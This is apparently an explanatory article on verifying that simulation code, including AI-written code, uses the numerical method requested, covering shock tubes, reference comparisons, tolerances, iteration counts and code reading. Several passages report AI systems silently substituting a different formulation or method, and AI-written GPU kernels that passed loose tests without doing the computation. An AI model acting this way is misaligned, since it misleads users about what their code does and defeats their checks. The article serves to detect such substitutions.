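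At a jump that the flow carries along, the average error shrinks at the same rate as the width of the smeared region. A second-order method therefore has an observed order of 2/3, and a fifth-order method has 5/6. Halving the grid spacing divides the errors of first- and second-order methods by 1.41 and 1.59 instead of 2 and 4, so a little noise can hide the difference between the two methods.

Shock waves are different because the flow on both sides runs into the shock and keeps pushing the smeared edge together, so the edge stays a few cells wide instead of spreading. Banks and colleagues give the convergence rate as first order. The tester should therefore expect an observed order of one at a shock whether the code uses a first-order or a second-order method. When a problem contains both kinds of jump, the error from the carried jumps shrinks more slowly and eventually dominates the total.

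Measuring these rates also requires an exact solution. Banks and Aslam's *Richardson Extrapolation for Linearly Degenerate Discontinuities* examines estimates of the order based on differences between runs, as in the three-run formula. For jumps that the flow carries along, the estimates generally disagreed with the theoretical rates, although the paper identifies one case where the approach works.

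### The shock tube

Sod (1978), in *A Survey of Several Finite Difference Methods*, compared numerical methods on a tube of gas with a thin wall in the middle. In the usual setup, given in CFD-Wiki's *Shock tube problem*, the gas starts at rest, with pressure 1 and density 1 on the left and pressure 0.1 and density 0.125 on the right. When the wall is removed, a shock moves to the right. A contact, the boundary between the gas from the two sides, follows the shock. The density jumps across the contact, but the pressure and velocity don't. A smooth expansion wave spreads to the left.

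For air, the exact velocity rises from 0 to a maximum of 0.927 between the expansion wave and the shock, so any higher velocity is an artefact of the method. After a single time step with Δt/Δx = 0.4, the two-step Lax-Wendroff method gives a velocity of 1.007 in the first cell to the right of the wall. Godunov's method, a simple shock-capturing scheme that calculates the flow between two cells from the exact solution for a jump between them, gives 0.805. As the run continues, Lax-Wendroff leaves ripples behind the shock. The shock tube can distinguish a central scheme like Lax-Wendroff from a second-order shock-capturing one, which the order test on a smooth function couldn't do.

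Ripples are strong evidence that the AI didn't use a shock-capturing scheme, but a lack of ripples is weaker evidence that it did. A programmer can add artificial viscosity to a central scheme to smooth them. Ramachandran and Salih (2020) report that Sod did this with the MacCormack scheme, a relative of Lax-Wendroff. They left the viscosity out of their own runs to evaluate the scheme itself more sensibly. Some central schemes also have limiters that prevent ripples. Liska and Wendroff (2001), in *Comparison of several difference schemes on 1D and 2D test problems*, ran one of these, by Jiang and Tadmor, on a variant of Sod's problem, and it resolved the shock without oscillation. The sizes of the errors didn't follow the schemes' formal orders, as a third-order scheme had an average density error of 2.2% and a first-order one 2.0%.

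A simpler problem from the same comparison does expose the Jiang-Tadmor scheme. Gas of density 1.4 sits next to gas of density 1, both at rest and at the same pressure, so nothing should change. Five of the ten schemes kept the boundary perfectly sharp, including the two that use a solver called HLLC to calculate the flow between cells. The other five, including the Jiang-Tadmor scheme, smeared it, with average errors between 0.5% and 1.5%. A user who asked for an HLLC scheme can therefore run this problem and check for any smearing.

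A shock can also reveal that the code uses a different form of the equation. In Burgers' equation without viscosity, the advection term can be written as u uₓ or as the x-derivative of u²/2. The two forms are identical for smooth solutions, and upwind differences are first order for both, so both would pass an order test with a smooth manufactured solution. But if u is 1 on the left of a jump and 0 on the right, the jump should move at speed 1/2. With the first form it never moves, because either u or its upwind difference is 0 at every grid point. The second form conserves the total of u and moves the jump at the right speed.

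### What an exact solution leaves untested

Benchmark problems can be solved exactly because they leave things out. Oberkampf and Trucano consider this the main practical weakness of classical solutions, which exist only for very simplified physics, materials and shapes. The problem of the two gases at rest has no motion, so it doesn't test how the code handles moving gas. The spring is linear, so it can't distinguish Crank-Nicolson from the implicit midpoint method, which evaluates the slope at the average of the old and new values. The two methods give the same results on any linear problem. A code can pass every test in this section and still use a different method from the one requested for a term that none of the tests contains.

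A comparison on a single grid adds little unless the tester knows in advance how the requested method should behave on that grid. For example, on the cooling slab with 20 grid intervals and 160 time steps, the substitute, forward Euler, looks nearly four times as accurate as the requested Crank-Nicolson method because forward Euler's time-stepping and grid errors partly cancel.

Commercial software has often relied on comparisons of this kind. The engineering programs ANSYS and ABAQUS each had about 270 documented verification tests in 2007, but Oberkampf and Trucano found that essentially all of them were meant to demonstrate "engineering accuracy" rather than to measure the numerical error carefully. According to one set of documentation, an exact comparison could require infinitely many elements or steps and was neither practical nor desirable. Oberkampf and Trucano disagreed completely,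 and an order test supports their view because it needs only a few finite grids.

Sandia's own solid mechanics program, Sierra/SM, had a similar gap. Cox's slides *Code Verification for a Solid Mechanics Code* (2018) report that it had 186 verification tests in 2012 but no active convergence tests. Most of the tests compared one numerical solution with one analytical solution. The *Sierra/SolidMechanics 4.48 Verification Tests Manual* describes a later version of the test suite in which several tests also check convergence every night.

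### When the exact solution is only approximate

Some exact solutions are infinite series, so the tester has to cut them off somewhere. If the cooling slab starts at a uniform temperature of 1 instead of a sine curve, the temperature at its centre is

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\left(e^{-\alpha\pi^2t} - \frac{1}{3}e^{-9\alpha\pi^2t} + \frac{1}{5}e^{-25\alpha\pi^2t} - \dots\right).$$

With α = 0.1 and t = 0.5, the first term alone gives 0.7773, but the full series gives 0.7723. If the tester uses only the first term, the measured error of a correct code will level off at 0.005, no matter how fine the grid is. The sum of the first two terms is accurate to about one part in a million.

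The exact solution may also be for slightly different equations from the ones the program solves. Oberkampf and Trucano give the example of the Blasius solution for flow over a flat plate, which relies on the simplifications of boundary layer theory. It is a good benchmark for a program that makes the same simplifications but a poor one for a program that solves the full Navier-Stokes equations, because a small disagreement could come from either the simplifications or an error in the code.

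*Solid Mechanics Code Verification* (Cox, 2018) shows how misleading a mismatch between the exact solution and the simulated problem can be. The test used a steel plate with a circular hole, pulled from the sides with a stress of 3,000 pounds per square inch. The classical solution assumes an infinite plate and linear elasticity, in which the deformation is tiny and the stress is proportional to it. Sierra/SM, the code being tested, solves nonlinear equations, and the modeled plate was finite, with edges 10.5 inches long. On the coarsest grids of two series, the observed order for the stress was about 0.55 and 0.66 instead of 1. On finer grids, the measured error stopped shrinking, and the displacement error grew towards a fixed value.

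To find out whether the code was at fault, Cox turned the classical displacements into a manufactured solution by adding the forces that make them satisfy the nonlinear equations. The same code then converged at orders of 2.005 for displacement and 1.0005 for stress, where theory predicts 2 and 1. This made the test much more complicated, with 89 lines of generated code for a single component of the stress.

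The cause was at the edges of the plate, where the model applied the full 3,000 pounds per square inch as if the edges were infinitely far from the hole. In the classical solution, the hole reduces the stress in the middle of the side edge by about 2.25%. This mismatch was acceptable for engineering work but much larger than the discretization error Cox wanted to measure. When he prescribed the classical displacements on the outer edges instead, the stress converged at the expected rate.

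An inexact reference like this can make a correct method look like a lower-order substitute. Suppose the true errors of a second-order code on three grids are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.0025, and an error in the reference adds 0.01 to each. The measured errors are then 0.05, 0.02 and 0.0125, and the observed orders are 1.32 and 0.68. A user who asked for a second-order method could easily mistake these for the results of a first-order method.

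Cox distinguishes three ranges of grid size in such a test. Higher-order error terms disturb the measured order on the coarsest grids, and the error of the reference solution disturbs it on the finest. The correct order appears only in between, in a range that can be narrow or missing, depending on the problem. With the classical displacements on all boundaries, the measured orders for the plate were correct at the original load, apart from a slight deviation in the displacement on the finest grid. When Cox increased the load by up to twenty times, the linear theory became less accurate, and the measured errors departed from the expected rate on coarser and coarser grids.

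## What does agreement with a reference implementation prove?

A tester with no usable exact solution can compare the delivered code with a reference implementation, a separate program that the tester trusts. If the user asked for Crank-Nicolson and the reference is an established heat-transfer package that uses BDF2, agreement is evidence that the delivered code gives the right temperatures. To learn whether the code uses Crank-Nicolson, the tester needs a reference that also uses it, with the same grid and time step.

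The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) similarly distinguishes solving the mathematical equations from solving the discretized problem, which is the arithmetic a given method prescribes on a given grid. A reference solution to the discretized problem lets a tester check a code even outside the asymptotic range, where the observed order is not very informative.

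### Agreement on a fine grid

As the grid gets finer, all convergent methods approach the same exact solution, so their results also approach each other. Agreement with a reference implementation therefore reveals less about which method produced the answer on a fine grid than on a coarse one.

Suppose the user asked for classical fourth-order Runge-Kutta on y′ = −y, and the tester has a trusted Runge-Kutta program. The table shows how much the results of three possible substitutes differ from that program's result at t = 1, with the same number of steps.

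| Steps | Forward Euler | Heun | Crank-Nicolson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 × 10⁻² | 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

With a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, Heun and Crank-Nicolson fail the comparison with the reference at 10 steps and pass at 100. Even forward Euler passes at 20,000 steps, which take a computer a fraction of a second. Refining until two programs agree is sensible for a user who only wants the right answer, but the agreement then doesn't show which method the program used. The rate at which the differences shrink still gives some evidence, and an order test measures that rate.

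A substituted method can match a very accurate reference more closely than the requested method would. If the user asked for forward Euler, perhaps to reproduce an old result, and the AI used Runge-Kutta instead, the code would agree with the reference far better than forward Euler could.

### Matching a single step

The remedy is to compare the programs on a coarse grid or after a single step. Take y′ = −y again, with y(0) = 1 and h = 0.1. Forward Euler uses only the slope at the start, which is −1, and gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Heun's method goes on to calculate the slope at 0.9, which is −0.9, and averages the two slopes to get 1 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905. Classical Runge-Kutta calculates four slopes:

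$$k_1 = -1, \qquad k_2 = -(1 - 0.05) = -0.95,$$

$$k_3 = -(1 - 0.05 \times 0.95) = -0.9525, \qquad k_4 = -(1 - 0.1 \times 0.9525) = -0.90475.$$

It then takes their weighted average:

$$y_1 = 1 + \frac{0.1}{6}\,(k_1 + 2k_2 + 2k_3 + k_4) = 0.9048375.$$

The tester can do this on paper or in a few lines of code, so the reference implementation can be small. The next table adds two implicit methods and a much larger step.

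| Method | After one step, h = 0.1 | After one step, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler | 0.9 | 0 |
| Backward Euler | 0.9090909 | 0.5 |
| Heun | 0.905 | 0.5 |
| Crank-Nicolson | 0.9047619 | 0.3333333 |
| Runge-Kutta | 0.9048375 | 0.375 |
| Exact solution | 0.9048374 | 0.3678794 |

If the program prints only four decimals, Crank-Nicolson, Runge-Kutta and the exact solution all appear as 0.9048 at h = 0.1. The larger step distinguishes these three, but Heun and backward Euler happen to give the same value at that step, so testing two step sizes is safer.

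Two programs that apply the same deterministic method to the same inputs should agree nearly to rounding error. They may add the slopes in a different order, which can change the last one or two of about sixteen digits. A tolerance of 10⁻¹² allows for that but is still about 80,000 times smaller than the gap between Runge-Kutta and the exact solution at h = 0.1. In single precision, which keeps only about seven digits, rounding error is nearly as large as that gap, so the tester should use the larger step.

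Some pairs of methods give the same result on y′ = −y, so a test needs a nonlinear equation to tell them apart. Heun's method and the explicit midpoint method are one such pair. Classical Runge-Kutta and Kutta's 3/8 rule, both fourth-order methods with four slopes, are another, and both give 0.9048375 after one step of h = 0.1 from y(0) = 1. With the same step and starting value on y′ = −y², Heun gives 0.9095 and the midpoint method 0.90975. Classical Runge-Kutta gives 0.90909119 and the 3/8 rule 0.90909097, a difference that is easy to detect in double precision.

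For the cooling slab, a good input is a temperature of 1 at a single grid point in the middle and 0 everywhere else. With αΔt/Δx² = 1/4, one step of forward Euler gives 0.5 at that point and 0.25 at each neighbour. All other points stay at exactly zero because the formula uses only the point itself and its immediate neighbours. Crank-Nicolson gives 0.633 at the middle point, 0.165 at each neighbour and 0.017 one point further out, and it changes every interior point because it is implicit. Even without a Crank-Nicolson program, a tester can rule out forward Euler if any point beyond the immediate neighbours is nonzero.

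A mismatch is weaker evidence than a match, because a program can use the requested method and still differ from the reference. The two programs may have different stopping tolerances in an iterative solver, different starting procedures for BDF2, or different sequences of random numbers. In a chaotic system, such as a weather model, differences in the last digit grow until two correct programs for the same method disagree completely, so the comparison needs a short run.

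A match to twelve digits on a nonlinear problem is strong evidence that the program uses the same method as the reference, but only for the code that ran. For example, a hybrid flow scheme that switches from central to upwind differences at high velocity would match a central-difference reference exactly on a slow flow, because the upwind code would never run.

### Tolerances that are too loose

Automatic comparisons usually accept an output x if it is close enough to the reference value y:

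$$|x - y| \le a + b\,|y|,$$

where a is the absolute tolerance and b the relative tolerance. Researchers have examined such checks most closely on GPU kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on graphics processors. Most of these kernels have no grid to refine, so a correct one should differ from its reference only by rounding error, much as in a one-step comparison.

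In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), Sarkar found that benchmarks for AI-written kernels typically use tolerances ten to a thousand times larger than the kernels' measured error, and test each kernel on only one input size. Sarkar assembled 15 correct kernels and nine with planted mistakes of the kind that language models make. A stricter test, with varied input sizes and a more precise reference, caught all nine and passed all 15. Because Sarkar planted the mistakes, the experiment doesn't measure how often real AI-written kernels contain them.

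One of the faulty kernels computes softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. It processes the list in blocks and fills the empty end of the last block with zeros instead of minus infinity, so the padding takes a share of the probability. When the list fills its blocks exactly, the mistake has no effect. The kernel therefore passed all ten tests with regular sizes, and a tighter tolerance would not have caught the mistake there. It failed 13 of 30 tests with randomly chosen sizes.

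Sarkar's *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) derives the tolerance from the errors of a correct kernel. It takes the largest error in each test and sets the tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. The new tolerances caught 82.4% of the faulty cases, up from 73.2%, but they also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct cases, while the old tolerances rejected none. For a simulation, the equivalent would be to run several trusted programs that use the requested method and measure how much their results differ.

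An absolute tolerance accepts an output of zero when the correct answer is smaller than the tolerance. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes a softmax test with correct outputs near 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and a tolerance of 0.01. An output of all zeros passes this test, and so did two AI-written kernels that didn't do the computation. A tester who compares small temperatures or concentrations should therefore use a relative tolerance.

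Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, audited 2,638 machine-generated kernels that a public system appeared to have accepted as correct. They found that 39.5% failed a check that needs no tolerance, such as whether the kernel crashes or gives the same bytes on every run. Most of these kernels had replaced an infinity or a "not a number" value with an ordinary number. If that check is left out, the failure rate falls to 8.7%, so the result depends heavily on whether one expects a kernel to handle such inputs. Another of their checks looks for something close to a substituted method, a kernel that adds up long sums in low precision where the reference keeps a more precise running total.

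### Tolerances that are too tight

A strict comparison can reject code that does exactly what the user asked. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, audited SciCode, a benchmark that asks language models to write research code and compares the output with stored reference answers. They found 263 defects in its 65 test problems. Of these, 192 caused the benchmark to reject correct solutions, while only eight made a test too lenient. After the corrections, twelve models solved between 84% and 98% of the subproblems, up from between 45% and 60%. The audit team did all the reviewing itself, so no one outside the team has confirmed the count.

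Thirteen of the defects were overly tight tolerances. One test allowed a relative difference of only 10⁻¹⁵, about five times the relative precision of the usual number format, and every correct implementation failed it.

A much larger group of 77 defects came from problems that left a convention open when the reference answer followed a specific one. One problem asked for the QR factorization of a matrix by Householder's method, which writes the matrix as a product of an orthogonal matrix Q and a triangular matrix R. The method zeroes the entries below the diagonal one column at a time. The last column has no such entries, so a programmer can either stop or apply one more step that only flips the sign of Q's last column and of one entry in R. Both versions are legitimate, but the benchmark accepted only the one with the extra step.

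The tester could avoid this by multiplying Q and R and comparing the product with the original matrix, since both versions give the same product. But the Gram-Schmidt method also gives that product, so a comparison that allows for harmless differences in convention can also fail to detect a different method. Hu and colleagues instead added the missing convention to the problem statement, and a user can do the same by stating the variant in the request. Someone who asks only for "fourth-order Runge-Kutta" has no good reason to reject the 3/8 rule, which is one such method.

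Random numbers caused another 22 defects. One test of a Monte Carlo method, which estimates an energy from many random samples, required a particular random sequence. The corrected test checks that the mean energy of a helium atom is within 0.05 hartree of the true value. This is fairer to correct programs, but a different Monte Carlo method with the right mean would also pass.

To identify a method, the tolerance has to be larger than the differences between legitimate implementations and smaller than the difference between the requested method and its nearest plausible substitute. In the one-step example, a wide range of tolerances meets both conditions. An iterative solver or single precision can make legitimate implementations differ so much that no tolerance does, but a larger step usually fixes this by increasing the difference between the methods. No tolerance works if the grid is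 so fine that the methods agree.

### Rebuilding a cosmology solver against CLASS

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a large solver over a few days, using an existing program, CLASS, as the reference. The solver predicts the statistical pattern of the afterglow of the Big Bang by following light, matter and neutrinos through the early universe. Cosmologists mainly use two such programs, CLASS and CAMB. Mishra-Sharma, who works at Anthropic, asked for a version with all the features of CLASS that could also calculate derivatives of its results. The target was to agree with CLASS to within 0.1%, about as closely as CLASS and CAMB agree with each other.

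Claude had instructions to build tests from the CLASS source code and run them continuously. When the results disagreed, it could compare intermediate values to find the stage where they first diverged. This matters because, as Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), an earlier version of the account, explains, an error in calculating recombination, when the first atoms formed, silently shifts every later stage. But two correct programs can also disagree on intermediate values if they use different gauge conventions, which are different choices of coordinates for the same physics. Claude sometimes confused these conventions.

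Mishra-Sharma reports "sub-percent" agreement across outputs, which is weaker than the 0.1% target. The new solver doesn't match CLASS acceptably in every regime, and for a while Claude tested it at only one set of cosmological parameters. Claude itself reconstructed the record of how accuracy improved during the project.

Agreement within 1% on whole curves, after a long chain of calculations, is good evidence that the solver has no gross physics error in the cases tested. It is little evidence of which numerical methods the solver uses. On the decay equation, ten steps of Heun, Crank-Nicolson, BDF2 or Runge-Kutta all come within about 0.3% of the exact answer, so any of them would meet the 1% standard.

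The account also gives an example entry from the agent's progress log, in which the agent abandons the time integrator Tsit5 because the equations are too stiff and switches to Kvaerno5. Both are fifth-order Runge-Kutta methods, but Tsit5 is explicit and Kvaerno5 is implicit. CLASS normally uses a variable-order relative of BDF2. With small enough steps, all three would agree to well under 1%, so a user could learn of such a switch from the log or the code, but probably not from the comparison with CLASS. Mishra-Sharma's stated goals concern features and accuracy, so a change of integrator would not have gone against them. If the user had requested Tsit5, the same entry would record a substitution, and the agreement with CLASS would look just as good.

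### Programs that share mistakes

Verification specialists have long been wary of comparing one code with another. Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf (2003), in *On the role of code comparisons in verification and validation*, call the practice "improper and dangerous" for validation. They concede that it may help with code verification, but want better tests to take precedence. According to the documentation for the flow solver Nalu, such comparisons aren't rigorous because the other program has its own discretization and iteration errors. The National Research Council adds that the reference code often can't be verified itself, and that it is difficult to make two large programs solve exactly the same problem.

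*A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007) likens a code comparison to a hypothesis test. The comparison can give a reason to prefer one program to another, but it supports no conclusion about either program on its own. This limitation matters less when checking for a substituted method, provided the reference's method is known for certain. If a reference labeled Crank-Nicolson actually used backward Euler, a correct Crank-Nicolson program would fail the comparison, while one that had substituted backward Euler would pass.

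Programs written separately can fail together more often than chance predicts, which makes their agreement less convincing. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, then ran every version on a million random inputs. The individual versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates.

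One problem in the SciCode audit specified an unusual weak form, the integral version of the equations that finite-element programs solve. Hu and colleagues looked at three models from different companies, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, working without the benchmark's expert background text. All three replaced the specified form with the textbook form without saying so. When the background text repeated the equations, they used the specified form.

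If a user had asked one of these models for the code and another for a reference, the two programs' results might well have matched because both used the wrong formulation. A reference from another AI system is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and one from the same system is presumably weaker still. The benchmark's stored answers followed the stated form, so code that substituted a different one failed the test. The failed test didn't show the cause, which Hu and colleagues identified by comparing each model's failing code with its passing code and reproducing the calculations.

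### What a reference finds cheaply

The reservations apply mainly to agreement, because a large disagreement between two programs always needs an explanation. *On Validating an Astrophysical Simulation Code* says that comparisons can only indicate possible problems, which is still useful when a run takes minutes and a full refinement study takes days. *Implementation of standard testbeds for numerical relativity* (2007) reports that comparing codes for Einstein's equations helped researchers improve the codes. A poor result prompted them to repeat other checks, such as convergence tests.

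On Dovelos's electrode problem, comparing results with one run of a trusted solver, to a tolerance of 1%, would have exposed four of the five planted mistakes that passed the mesh study.

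## Which substitutions leave no trace in the answer?

A reference implementation can reveal a substituted method only if the substitution changes the numerical results, and changing the linear solver may not. A user might request a particular solver for the linear equations in each Crank-Nicolson step, or for the single large system that a steady problem produces. If the system has a unique solution, every solver that succeeds will find it. An AI can therefore use direct elimination instead of a requested multigrid solver, and the code will pass every accuracy test that a multigrid code would pass.

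The usual example is the Poisson equation, which describes the steady temperature of a heated plate, among other things. On a square with N × N interior grid points a distance h = 1/(N + 1) apart, the standard second-order formula gives one equation per point:

$$u_{i,j} = \frac{1}{4}\left(h^2 f_{i,j} + u_{i+1,j} + u_{i,j+1} + u_{i-1,j} + u_{i,j-1}\right).$$

The discretization error comes from these N² equations, whichever solver the program uses. Gaussian elimination solves them directly. Jacobi iteration starts from a guess and repeatedly recalculates each value from the old values of its four neighbours. The conjugate gradient method also improves a guess, but each new search direction is chosen to avoid undoing earlier progress. Multigrid smooths the error with a few Jacobi-like sweeps, then corrects what remains on coarser grids, which require less computation.

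### The same errors from different solvers

Stonko, Khuvis and Gobbert (2014), in *Numerical Methods to Solve 2-D and 3-D Elliptic Partial Differential Equations*, ran several solvers on a Poisson problem with the exact solution sin²(πx) sin²(πy). The iterative solvers stopped when the imbalance left in the equations fell below a millionth of the size of the right-hand side. Each table cell gives the values for N = 32, 64 and 128. The errors are the largest on the grid, multiplied by 10,000. Successive over-relaxation (SOR) moves each value further than needed to satisfy its equation, to speed up convergence. Preconditioning transforms the system into one that conjugate gradients can solve in fewer iterations.

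| Solver | Error × 10⁴ | Iterations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination, dense storage | 30.13, 7.78, 1.98 | none | 0.06, 0.39, 9.95 |
| Elimination, sparse storage | 30.13, 7.78, 1.98 | none | under 0.01, 0.01, 0.03 |
| Jacobi | 30.11, 7.77, 1.96 | 2,902, 11,258, 44,331 | 0.13, 1.46, 17.19 |
| SOR | 30.13, 7.78, 1.97 | 92, 181, 359 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.20 |
| Conjugate gradients | 30.13, 7.78, 1.98 | 48, 96, 192 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.13 |
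| Preconditioned conjugate gradients | 30.13, 7.78, 1.98 | 19, 28, 40 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.06 |

Between the two finer grids, the observed order is 2.01 for Jacobi and 2.00 for all the others. *A Comparison of Solving the Poisson Equation Using Several Numerical Methods* (Swatski, Khuvis and Gobbert, 2014) uses the same problem and notes that the plots for N = 32 don't depend on the solver.

Jacobi's errors are slightly smaller because it stops early. The solution of the discretized equations is a little too high on this problem, and Jacobi approaches it from below, starting from a guess of zero, so stopping short cancels part of the error. The shortfall is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ on every grid, while the discretization error shrinks as the grid is refined. At N = 1,024 the shortfall cancels almost half of the discretization error, and Jacobi's observed order rises to 2.7. A tester who saw this might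 suspect a slowly converging solver, but a tighter stopping tolerance would remove this effect.

### Why the solver still matters

At N = 32, every solver in the table finished in 0.13 seconds or less. At N = 1,024, Jacobi took 17 hours, conjugate gradients 53 seconds and sparse elimination 3 seconds. A user who tries the code on a small grid may not notice the substitution until the real problem fails to finish.

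A solver can run out of memory before its run time becomes too long. Dense storage keeps every entry of the matrix, including the zeros, so it needs N⁴ numbers. These take up about 34 gigabytes at N = 256 and 550 gigabytes at N = 512. Stonko and colleagues ran out of memory at N = 512 on a machine with 64 gigabytes. Sparse storage keeps only the nonzero entries, at most five per equation. With sparse storage, the same elimination reached N = 8,192, though on a machine with more memory.

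A solver that suits the test problem can also be a bad choice for the real one. In two dimensions, sparse elimination was faster than preconditioned conjugate gradients wherever it had enough memory. In three dimensions with N = 128, elimination took 513 seconds and conjugate gradients took 8, and at N = 256 elimination ran out of memory. Some users also care which solver was used, for example because they want to publish a comparison of running times. That comparison would be wrong, even with correct temperatures, if the timings reported for "multigrid" came from elimination.

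### Counting iterations

Salari's blind tests suggested that order-of-accuracy tests miss changes that affect only efficiency. To detect a substituted solver, the tester has to measure how much work the solver does, most simply by tracking how the iteration count grows with N. In the table, doubling N nearly quadruples the iteration count for Jacobi and doubles it for conjugate gradients.

The Jacobi count can be predicted. Each iteration multiplies the slowest-shrinking part of the error by

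$$\cos(\pi h) \approx 1 - \frac{\pi^2h^2}{2},$$

so reducing that part by a factor of a million takes about 2.8(N + 1)² iterations. The formula gives 3,049, 11,830 and 46,595 for the three grids, each about 5% above the measured count. For conjugate gradients, the count grows in proportion to N, because it depends on the square root of the quantity that governs Jacobi.

Multigrid's cycle count hardly grows as the grid is refined, because each grid removes the part of the error that varies on its own scale. A multigrid script from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville needed 8, 8 and 7 cycles on another boundary-value problem at N = 32, 64 and 128. In *Hierarchical multigrid approaches for the finite cell method* (2020), one version needed 7 cycles on each of four grids, while another, with a different smoother and elements of higher degree, rose from 31 to 37. Demmel explains in *Applied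 Numerical Linear Algebra* that an iteration that only averages neighbouring values can't match this. It moves information one grid point at a time, so one side of the grid needs about N iterations to affect the other.

The growth rate doesn't always identify the solver. The iteration counts of SOR and conjugate gradients both double when N doubles. SOR's count is about twice as high, but a tighter tolerance or a worse starting guess could also raise the count. If the program allows it, the tester can stop the solver after one or two iterations and compare the values with those of a trusted version, as in the one-step comparison of time integrators. This also reveals a direct solver, which returns the finished answer regardless of the iteration limit.

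A constant cycle count doesn't prove that a multigrid code is good either. *A Multigrid Tutorial* warns that a wrongly implemented one can still perform quite well, sometimes better than other solvers. Beginners often write code that leaves 20% to 30% of the error after each cycle of a model problem, when proper tuning would leave about 5%. Reducing the error by a factor of a million takes ten cycles at 25% and five at 5%. Few users would object to ten cycles, but the book cautions that the defect may matter more on harder problems.

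The tester should also check where the iteration count comes from. A program can print any number, so it is safer for the tester to add a counter for multiplications by the matrix or sweeps over the grid.

### Timing the run

Timing can reveal which solver ran, even in a compiled program that prints no counts. Cornell University's *Parallelism and locality in simulation* (2015), citing Demmel's book, lists how the work grows for a two-dimensional Poisson problem. When N, the number of grid points per side, doubles, the time should rise by a factor of 64 for dense elimination, 16 for Jacobi, 8 for conjugate gradients and 4 for multigrid.

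Small runs don't show these factors clearly because fixed overhead takes up much of the time. As N doubled from 32 to 64, 128 and 256, the time for dense elimination grew by factors of 6.5, 26 and 41, still short of 64. From N = 128 onwards, each doubling multiplied the time for conjugate gradients by between 6.8 and 8.4. Two small runs could therefore make dense elimination look like conjugate gradients, so the tester should time at least three or four sizes and give most weight to the largest.

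Run times also depend on the machine and the software. At N = 8,192, sparse elimination took 281 seconds with enough memory and 415 when the computer had to use its hard drive as overflow. For Jacobi at N = 512, Swatski and colleagues measured 66 minutes in Matlab and 101 in Octave, a free program that runs the same code, with 700,881 iterations in both.

### Counting calls to the right-hand side

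A similar count can help to identify a time integrator without an exact solution or a second run. Programs for an equation y′ = f(t, y) usually put the right-hand side f in a separate function, and the tester can add a line that counts each call. Forward Euler makes one call per step, Heun's method and the explicit midpoint method make two, and classical Runge-Kutta makes four. In a run with 20 steps, classical Runge-Kutta should therefore make 80 calls. If the count is 20, the code doesn't use that method with the requested step.

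The number alone can mislead. Kutta's 3/8 rule also makes four calls per step, and so does a forward Euler code that secretly divides each step into four. Recording the times at which the calls happen separates them:

| Method | Times of the four calls |
|---|---|
| Classical Runge-Kutta | t, t + h/2, t + h/2, t + h |
| Kutta's 3/8 rule | t, t + h/3, t + 2h/3, t + h |
| Forward Euler in quarter steps | t, t + h/4, t + h/2, t + 3h/4 |

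An adaptive library routine chooses its own step size, so it usually makes about the same total number of calls to f when the user halves the requested step. Implicit methods such as backward Euler have no fixed number of calls per step. On a nonlinear problem, the number depends on the equation solver. A program for a linear problem, such as the cooling slab, may have no separate function f whose calls can be counted.

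### What reading the source can settle

If the source code is available, the tester can also read it to see which solver or integrator the program uses. Verification specialists have put little weight on reading code. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, calls it "neither necessary nor sufficient for verification" and wants testers to treat the code as a black box. He argues that people can read a program endlessly without being able to claim that it solves its equations correctly. But if grid refinement shows second-order accuracy, he says, it would take "some strange coding" to make that result misleading.

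That is a good argument about whether a program solves its equations correctly. But a user who wants to know which method the program uses has a narrower question, and black-box accuracy tests can't answer it when two solvers give the same numbers. In that case, the source code is direct evidence. Roache accepts that reading the code could usefully establish whether each subprogram performs its intended task, and says that a quality certificate could require it, but he declines to call this verification.

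Reading takes care, because a small difference in the code can change the method. Gauss-Seidel iteration is like Jacobi but uses each new value as soon as it is available, which halved the iteration count on the Poisson problem, from 2,902 to 1,452 at N = 32. For a one-dimensional problem without a source term, this Python line, inside a loop over the grid points, is Gauss-Seidel:

`u[i] = (u[i-1] + u[i+1]) / 2`

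The next line applies the same formula to a whole NumPy array at once. It is Jacobi, because NumPy calculates all the averages before it stores any of them:

`u[1:-1] = (u[:-2] + u[2:]) / 2`

In Matlab, Stonko and colleagues switched from sparse to dense elimination with the single command `A=full(A)`. At N = 256, this raised the running time from 0.14 to 411 seconds but left the printed error unchanged.

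The reader also has to confirm that the program runs the relevant lines. In the flow codes Roy and colleagues tested, the second-order formula was in the source, but a mistake elsewhere set its gradients to zero, which made the scheme first-order. A function named `multigrid_solve` may call a direct solver, and a comment can name a method that the code below it doesn't use. A counter or debugger shows which lines ran.

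### Language models as readers

In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked language models to identify what simulation code does. They collected 32 short Python solvers for the heat, wave, Burgers and Navier-Stokes equations, half open-source and half written by Anthropic's Claude Code. For each solver, they made a physically invalid twin with a defect such as a flipped sign or an extra term. They prepared both versions in four forms, for a total of 256 scripts: with the original comments, without comments, with comments from a solver for a different equation and method, and with meaningless variable and function names.

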